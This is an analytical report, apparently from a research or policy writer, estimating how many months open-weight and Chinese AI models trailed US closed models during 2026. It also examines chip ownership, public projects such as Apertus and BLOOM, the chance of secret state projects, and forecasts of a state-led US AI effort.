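Analysts calculate an open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

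Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had come close in October 2025 with 150.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's score on 18 November with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind at release. Epoch calculates the lag for each day, and the lag grows until a better open model appears. If none had appeared by 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ended, the lag would have exceeded six months.

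These scores are uncertain. K2.6's plausible range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might be as good as some closed models that scored higher. Epoch's main estimate allows for this by recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It treats an open model as caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that rule, open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average would have been six months. The six-month figure is closer to what most people mean by "behind", because a model that scores higher in only 5% of recalculations is probably the weaker one.

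Epoch's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The two averages cover very different periods, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the lag is widening.

Epoch also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. That lag is longer than the one for open models, partly because Meta's American Llama models were the leading open models for much of 2023 and 2024. By 2026 the two lags were almost the same, because the best Chinese models were mostly open. The open model K2.6, for example, scored higher than a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

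### Public and private tests

DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026, with test results that put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. On three sets of school mathematics competition problems, V4 scored 96% or 97%, about as well as the best American models. These problems barely distinguish strong models any more, because all of them get nearly everything right. V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the two tests whose questions are not public. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles.

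CAISI then combined the results on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

A larger set of tests shows the same pattern. In the spring of 2026, the best open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions, but only four to six months behind on nine public ones. If the private tests are accurate, the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Developers may train on public questions deliberately, or pick them up by accident when they collect text from the web. But private tests can exaggerate the gap. People who run them often use outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and those companies sometimes run open models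 badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 on chips it rented itself, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's neutrality, and points out that CAISI finds a widening gap while the private company Artificial Analysis finds a steady one. But CAISI's next result was more favourable to China. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found the new Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI's willingness to publish this promptly suggests that it is not determined to show China falling behind.

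The lag also depends on the ability being tested. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking. Open models were also about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

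### Had Kimi K3 caught up?

When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

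They had some good evidence. K3 beat every American model at building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. It was also among the best at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. This skill is valuable to a company short of chips, because faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged US models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. On the first, K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and below Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older. On the second, K3 scored 155.5, between two OpenAI models from February and March.

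More than half of Artificial Analysis's index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's strengths. The index is a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. K3 was much weaker on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Moonshot's own tests were selective too. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested agent tasks or image understanding, and none tested hacking, biology, very long documents or advanced mathematics.

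DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also looked much closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. The Artificial Analysis figures for both models come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Model | Lag on the developer's own tests | Lag on Artificial Analysis's index | Lag on broader or private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 2 months | 2.2 months | 8 months (CAISI) |
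| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Up to 2 months, for coding | 3.4 months | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 to 2 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch's index, preliminary) |

K3 had caught up at some kinds of programming, but not in general. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind and guessed six. He thought its benchmark scores probably overstate its ability, partly because Moonshot tested it at maximum effort, where it usually writes far more text before answering than Fable or Sol does in similar tests.

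### The autumn of 2026

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Those scores put the Chinese model 28% behind.

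China had not fallen that far behind in a few weeks. A percentage gap depends on how hard the test is, since every model would score nearly 100% on an easy enough one. Artificial Analysis had also just revised its index, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. American companies had meanwhile released much better models. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first reached 47 on the revised index.

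Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models may now be up to nine months behind, compared with the three to six months that Mozilla estimated for open models in September. It doesn't explain the nine-month figure, but a growing lag is plausible. Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* in early December that Epoch's index still showed China nowhere close to catching up. The best estimate for the end of 2026 is probably a lag of six months or somewhat more on demanding general work. The lag on routine programming is likely to be shorter.

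### Unreleased models

All these estimates compare models that developers have released or announced. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April. The public first got a model about as capable on 9 June, with Fable 5. Anthropic's staff were therefore about three and a half months ahead of its ordinary customers.

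Chinese companies also finish their models some time before releasing them, so only the extra time that American companies wait should be added to the lag between the two countries, not the whole three and a half months. Scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing might add about a month, and suspects that in July they were also holding back finished models because they were unsure what the government would allow.

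A lag calculated from K3's score measures only how long ago closed models were as good as K3. Defenders and governments need to know when an open model will be as good as today's best closed one, which requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 extended the trend on Epoch's index and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos (with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months) and more than a year after Anthropic's staff first used it. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same rate, and one unusually good model could prove it wrong.

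### Faster progress and the cost of running models

A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

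The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that the best models can handle has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a company six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the length doubled every two months, the same lag would leave it with tasks only an eighth as long. Mowshowitz made this point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, though "the months are denser now".

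China's weaker chips also limit how many copies of a model it can run. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's chip also reads from its memory about five times as fast, and memory speed limits how quickly a model can generate text. China could compensate by using more chips, but it is short of chips too.

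For someone who needs only a few copies, though, price matters more, and open models have the advantage on price. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

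### Chips and people

Qian argues that the shortage of advanced chips and memory now holds China back most. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cheap power is of little use to a developer without enough chips to run on it.

The Commerce Department's November rule against renting chips abroad may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting its software for them. The move will make DeepSeek less vulnerable to American rules, but Huawei's chips are much weaker.

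Chip shortages also make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit researchers, who want computing power to try out their ideas. Qian reports that Chinese companies can offer less of it than American ones, and about an eighth of the pay. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

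China's supposed advantage in data is probably also small. Only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, so Chinese and American developers begin training their models on much the same text. Developers increasingly improve their models after this first stage, using specialised exercises and expert examples. This later training made up about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that it would reach 55% by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies material for it is still young.

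### How Chinese developers stay close

Chinese models are only months behind, which is surprising given these disadvantages. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch calls its figure for Grok speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Compared with GPT-5, whose compute figure is also speculative, K2.5 used about an eleventh as much and scored a little lower. Even so, Chinese developers evidently need far less compute to reach a given level than the companies that reached it first.

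Companies that are behind stay close to the leaders partly because they can see which methods worked and skip many of the failed experiments. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adds that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, which helps the country's developers stay near the frontier with limited compute. For example, Moonshot can use an improvement as soon as DeepSeek publishes it.

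Distillation is the disputed part of the explanation. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training their models on millions of exchanges with American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Anthropic can see suspicious patterns in how customers use its models, so its accusation is serious evidence that some distillation took place. But it cannot tell how much distillation improved a competitor's model, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

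Fable 5, which the White House accused Moonshot of distilling, is unlikely to explain most of K3's abilities. Fable came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic had switched it off for about half of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for some late fine-tuning, but hardly for the main training of such a large model. Older Claude models had been available for much longer and could have contributed more.

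Scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in how quickly models have improved. Since about the autumn of 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the ease of following a leader or training aimed at well-known tests. Scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies and doesn't think the method is a good one. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" but still thinks it is a very good model. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, a competitor, also considers K3 genuinely capable, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

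Better evidence may come as distillation gets harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and American companies increasingly hide their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. DeepSeek is reportedly already struggling with this. If Chinese models improve more slowly in 2027, distillation was probably important, but the tighter rules on renting chips would also slow them down. The clearest test would be a Chinese company that kept its chip supply and lost only its access to American models.

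## How fast state-led, public and community projects move

The best-known open language models from governments, universities and volunteers were mostly about two years behind those of the leading American companies when they came out. Moonshot and DeepSeek stay within months of those companies with far fewer chips. A government that made a serious effort might do much better, but it would first have to get the chips, and companies now own nearly all of them.

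### Who owns the chips

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that scientists shared for many kinds of research. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its own models. Epoch AI estimates that companies owned 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, while public capacity grew 1.8-fold.

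Only part of the other 20% is public. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that the share governments and universities owned outright fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025. The rest of the 20% had mixed owners or were private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. If both sectors had kept growing at their previous rates, the purely public share would be about 8% by the end of 2026.

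These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. It probably overstates the public share, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. But public bodies can use more chips than they own by renting from cloud companies.

A newer count by Epoch AI is consistent with this, though it doesn't separate public owners from smaller companies. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Every government, university and other company shared the remaining 29%.

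The newest American government supercomputer is small compared with OpenAI's computing capacity. Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, has just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Its peak speed is equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Lux therefore has about 0.6% of the capacity that OpenAI had almost a year earlier. Roughly half of Lux's computing time goes to AMD, which helped pay for it.

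Governments also build more slowly than companies do. Lux opened a little over a year after AMD and the Energy Department agreed to build it. xAI built Colossus, a far larger machine, in just over four months (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory wants a centre with 100,000 chips but expects private investors to put up at least $6 billion for the first phase.

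Lux is part of the Genesis Mission, the US government's largest AI programme for science, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Twenty federal agencies have together promised the mission more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department alone expects to commit more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year. One of the programme's challenges is to speed up the design of weapons components.

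Genesis's stated aim, though, is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, not to build a frontier model. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a system that lets scientists pick a frontier model and start using it without waiting for procurement. The programme's partners have contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The government is mostly a customer and partner of companies that already have the models and the chips.

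Governments could not easily regain the lead through spending. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investors put 14 times that amount into American AI in 2025 alone.

Other governments are also spending more on chips. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes how governments are generally moving away from leaving AI to the market and are building their own cloud services, datasets and models. Of the government projects tracked in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% concern infrastructure such as data centres and 32% concern models. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

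### What public and community projects have built

The table compares five of the best-known models from outside the big companies. The compute estimates for BLOOM, Falcon and INTELLECT-1 assume six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The same rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus, close to its developers' figure of 6.7 × 10²⁴.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Closest closed model |
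|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | About 1,000 researchers, on a French public supercomputer | July 2022 | 4 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020), which was the same size |
| Falcon 180B | A research institute of the Abu Dhabi government | September 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, a start-up, with about 30 contributors of chips | November 2024 | 6 × 10²² | Weaker than GPT-3.5 |
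| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | The best models of about 2023, by one user's estimate |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle | November 2025 | 1–2 × 10²⁴ | No direct match; Ai2 compared it mainly with open models |

Berg and Ho put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶. Each of the five used less than a third of GPT-4's compute. The Abu Dhabi institute's Falcon came closest to the frontier of its day, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

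Apertus is the best documented of the five. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run of the largest version took about 6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would have cost $12 to $18 million, a trivial amount for a company like OpenAI. OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about three and a half hours, if it could have been spread perfectly across them.

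The figure of 6 million chip-hours excludes failures and downtime. The developers think a team that already had everything working could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. A public project should therefore budget for nearly 50% more chip-hours than the training requires.

Many of the delays arose because the Swiss team used a machine built for other kinds of science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems. When researchers contacted large numbers of websites to check whether the owners allowed AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for a cyberattack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they needed. Preparing the text for training temporarily slowed the shared storage. During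 training, engineers had to work around a faulty chip driver and patch the operating system to stop it crashing.

A company with a dedicated cluster avoids some of these problems, and its engineers have usually dealt with the others before. But the shared machine had the advantage that the centre could reassign chips from other groups to Apertus when a deadline approached, so the project didn't have to own all the chips it needed at its busiest.

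### Why Apertus is two years behind

In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The gap may have been larger, since the developers' own tests show Apertus still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

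Lack of compute can't fully explain this lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4, took slightly less compute than Apertus and came out less than five months later. A public project with the same compute and Moonshot's methods could in principle have been months behind instead of years.

Design explains part of the difference. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, whereas K2.5 uses only a small fraction of its own and so gets more out of the same compute. Moonshot had also trained several large models before, and may have learned from the outputs of American models.

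The Swiss team also chose to limit its training data, using only openly available text and removing pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners objected. The text covered more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. That mix made Apertus better at translation and probably worse at programming. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data and that this hurts performance.

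Apertus also improves slowly. Version 1.5 arrived in July 2026, ten months after the first, and could understand images. The developers plan version 2.0 for 2027. Artificialy considers 1.5 much better, but still behind other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said at the release that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre. Being slow therefore doesn't mean the project has failed by its own aims. But a country that wants its own AI so that no foreign company can cut it off would have to accept a weaker model or spend much more.

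### Volunteers and non-profits

Community projects have even less compute than public ones. In BLOOM, an unusually large community project, researchers from many countries trained a model on a supercomputer near Paris with a French public grant worth about €3 million. They published it about two years after OpenAI described GPT-3. ChatGPT appeared four months later, and BLOOM's volunteers had no comparable system.

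Ai2 has lasted longer because it has permanent staff and donors. It trained Olmo 3 32B in 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $3 to $4 million at the same rental prices. It publishes its data and code as well as its weights, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues name it among the few organisations whose models others could reproduce.

Prime Intellect tried to train its INTELLECT-1 model without a large data centre. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast cables. Prime Intellect had each site train on its own for about a hundred steps before exchanging results with the others, so ordinary internet connections were enough. At its peak, the run used 112 H100 chips on three continents.

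The method worked, but a project still needs enough chips. Training Apertus on 112 chips would have taken more than six years. Companies could also adopt the method, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to spread training over several sites as they run short of electricity in any one place. Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from weights that Z.AI had published in China.

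Volunteers are therefore unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch. They can do a lot with published models, but they depend on companies continuing to publish them.

### Who decides, and who can object

A publicly funded model doesn't necessarily serve the public, and Falcon is the clearest example. An institute of the Abu Dhabi government decided to train Falcon and owned the result, so it arguably meets the definition of a state-led project. Anyone could download the weights, but residents of Abu Dhabi cannot vote out the government that decided what to build.

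Two professors in Lausanne and a researcher in Zurich lead Apertus, and the initiative behind it has a steering committee, according to *Apertus*, the launch statement from EPFL in Lausanne. Swiss voters don't choose these people, but the universities and the supercomputing centre are public institutions in a democracy, and the Swiss can openly debate how much of the national supercomputer one model should get. The project's community manager told Swissinfo that people are already debating this.

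Outsiders can check far more of Apertus than of a Chinese model. The developers published the weights, the code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and scripts that rebuild the training data. This matters for political control because the Swiss team shaped its model's politics too, training Apertus to answer controversial questions in line with a charter of constitutional values. Anyone can read the charter in an appendix to the technical report and object to it, whereas outsiders had to question DeepSeek's R1 thousands of times to learn what it censored.

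If a Swiss minister wanted Apertus to avoid discussing a scandal, officials would have to persuade the researchers to change the data, the training or the charter. A critic could then compare the new version with the old one and look for the change in the published material. This would not always work, because developers could publish incomplete records. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* page already lists one omission: in their summary of the training data, the developers disclose that they used web crawlers but give no details about how. Still, a secret change would be much riskier for a minister in Switzerland than in China, where the law requires political control.

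Ai2 discloses about as much as the Swiss project but answers to its board and donors, and Prime Intellect answers to its investors. Outsiders can contest their choices mainly by copying and changing the work. This is a real check on a model's output, but only for groups that can afford to retrain it.

A weak model can still help people hold a government to account. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on its own computers to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament and find politicians who contradicted themselves. According to CSCS, this has turned up stories that would otherwise take days of manual research. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company. Neither job needs a frontier model, but defending a ministry against AI-assisted hackers might well need one, and Apertus would be a poor choice for that.

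When independent people run publicly funded models and outsiders can inspect the work, these models are better for the public than state-controlled ones. So far, publicly funded models have been too weak to replace the leading companies' models for demanding tasks.

### China's institutes and companies

China first tried to build large AI models through state institutes. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit backed by the city government, announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, trained a large Chinese-language model with Huawei that year. Neither institute produced a widely used chatbot. Tang Jie, the professor who led Wu Dao, also helped found Zhipu, now Z.AI.

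Private companies have led Chinese AI since then. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it listed seven developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training. All seven were companies, and ByteDance was the only Chinese one. The list is incomplete, since it omits Anthropic, but no state institute was an obvious candidate.

The Chinese state still influences these companies through investments, subsidies, rules and purchases, and its institutes train researchers and publish their own models. But there is no public evidence that officials decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot starts a training run. China's closeness to the frontier therefore mostly shows what companies can do with state support, and we can infer little from it about how fast a Chinese state-led project would move.

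China also owns the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. That ranking is a poor guide to AI because it measures the very precise arithmetic that scientists use for simulations, whereas developers train AI models with much less precise arithmetic on specialised chips. Lux, for example, was built for AI but ranks only 14th.

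### Could a state-led project be secret?

Nobody has published good evidence of a secret state-led project near the frontier, in China or the United States. This is only limited reassurance, because states can hide computers. Pilz and colleagues list OceanLight, a Chinese machine that was the first AI supercomputer in their data to pass 100,000 processors, but few details of it are public. The main supercomputer ranking relies on owners to submit their machines, so a government can keep a machine off the list by not submitting it.

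A government could hide a small AI project more easily than a large one. Training a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,700 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. The chips would fit into an ordinary data centre and use a few megawatts. Training on the scale of Grok 4 would take roughly 145,000 H100s. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, they would need more than 200 megawatts, about as much as 180,000 American households use. A foreign government would probably notice the building, the power lines and the chip orders, although it might not learn what the machine was for.

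A state could therefore quite easily train a secret model that was months or years behind the frontier, but overtaking the leading companies without anybody noticing would be much harder. For China, a secret frontier project would also take chips from companies that are already short of them. An easier way to get a secret model would be to take one that a company had already trained and fine-tune it for the army.

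### The forecasting workshop

In 2025, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* tried to estimate how likely the US government is to lead the decisive project. It drew on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy.

They asked about the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. They used the strict test for a state-led project, which requires the government to both control the training and acquire the model. It would not be enough for a president to have the power to halt a company's training but choose not to use it, or for a law to make the company hand over a copy afterwards.

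On average the participants gave a 34% chance that the project would be state-led, with a 90% interval of 11–61%. The forecasters said 28% and the policy experts 40%. They divided the total between five scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government leads a consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One company does the work under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory does it from start to finish | 4% |
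| The government nationalises a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to do it | 3% |

The participants favoured a consortium partly because the government would not have to pick a winner. They thought government laboratories were too far behind in chips and talent. They also thought nationalisation would meet political resistance and could drive staff away. If the government did lead a project, they gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a one-in-six chance that such an agency would control the first system.

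Before their final answers, the participants saw how often the government had led comparable projects in the past. The researchers had classified 35 American innovations:

| Type of innovation | Led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
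| Past AI developments | 23% |

Weighting every type equally gave an estimate of 59%, with an interval of 21–88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts slightly after seeing these figures, and their first forecasts closely predicted their final ones. They evidently trusted the history of AI more than the history of megaprojects.

They were probably right to, because few companies could pay for a project of that size for most of the twentieth century, so the 78% partly reflects who had the money. War also matters. In a separate, rougher count of about 27 technologies since 1886, the US government controlled 35% of those invented during the world wars and the Cold War, but 19% of the others.

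Eleven people are a small sample, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast such events years ahead. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a similar event at only 13%. Four participants argued that a slow-moving government might not act in time if the system arrived within a few years. AI progress has sped up since then, which strengthens their argument. The government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 show that it is willing to intervene, but none would have met the workshop's definition. An estimate somewhat below 34% therefore seems reasonable now, unless a war or a sudden Chinese lead changes the government's priorities.

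### How much a national project could speed things up

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, asked what would happen if the US government started an AI project and put all the country's AI chips into it. They assumed that the project had political support and as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, 0.8% of GDP, which would now be about $244 billion a year. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share.

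They supposed that the project spent this much for three years, with 80% going on hardware. A dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second from an H100, and they expected this to improve 1.3-fold each year. They then assumed a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips working at 40% of their theoretical speed. Less precise arithmetic would double the output:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

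As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two results and is about 500 times the compute of Grok 3 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

The compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to five-fold a year without a national project. If it grew four-fold a year from Grok 3, a company would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029. A national project that reached that level at the end of 2027 would be a little under two years ahead.

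Pooling the country's chips accounts for about one of those years. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest company has, which is about a year's growth. Most of the rest seems to come from putting a much larger share of the chips into a single run. The extra money matters less than one might expect, because $244 billion a year was close to what Nvidia's American customers were already on course to spend.

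Berg and Ho give several reasons for doubt. A government might start such a project only during a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and the war could cut off the supply. Buying so many chips at once could raise their price. Developers also need experiments and trial runs before they can trust a much larger run, and these take some time whatever the budget.

They thought electricity would not be a serious obstacle. They estimated the need at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and noted that companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Their estimate now looks optimistic. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need nearly 30 gigawatts, or about 15 even if newer chips were twice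 as efficient.

### What companies have built since

Companies have far exceeded the spending that Berg and Ho imagined for the government. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year.

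The chips have arrived quickly too. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and the five big American owners' 71% share would be about 14 million. If their stock kept tripling each year, as the world's did in 2025, they would have passed 27 million in the summer of 2026, more than a year before the date in Berg and Ho's scenario. The comparison is inexact because the newer count includes chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

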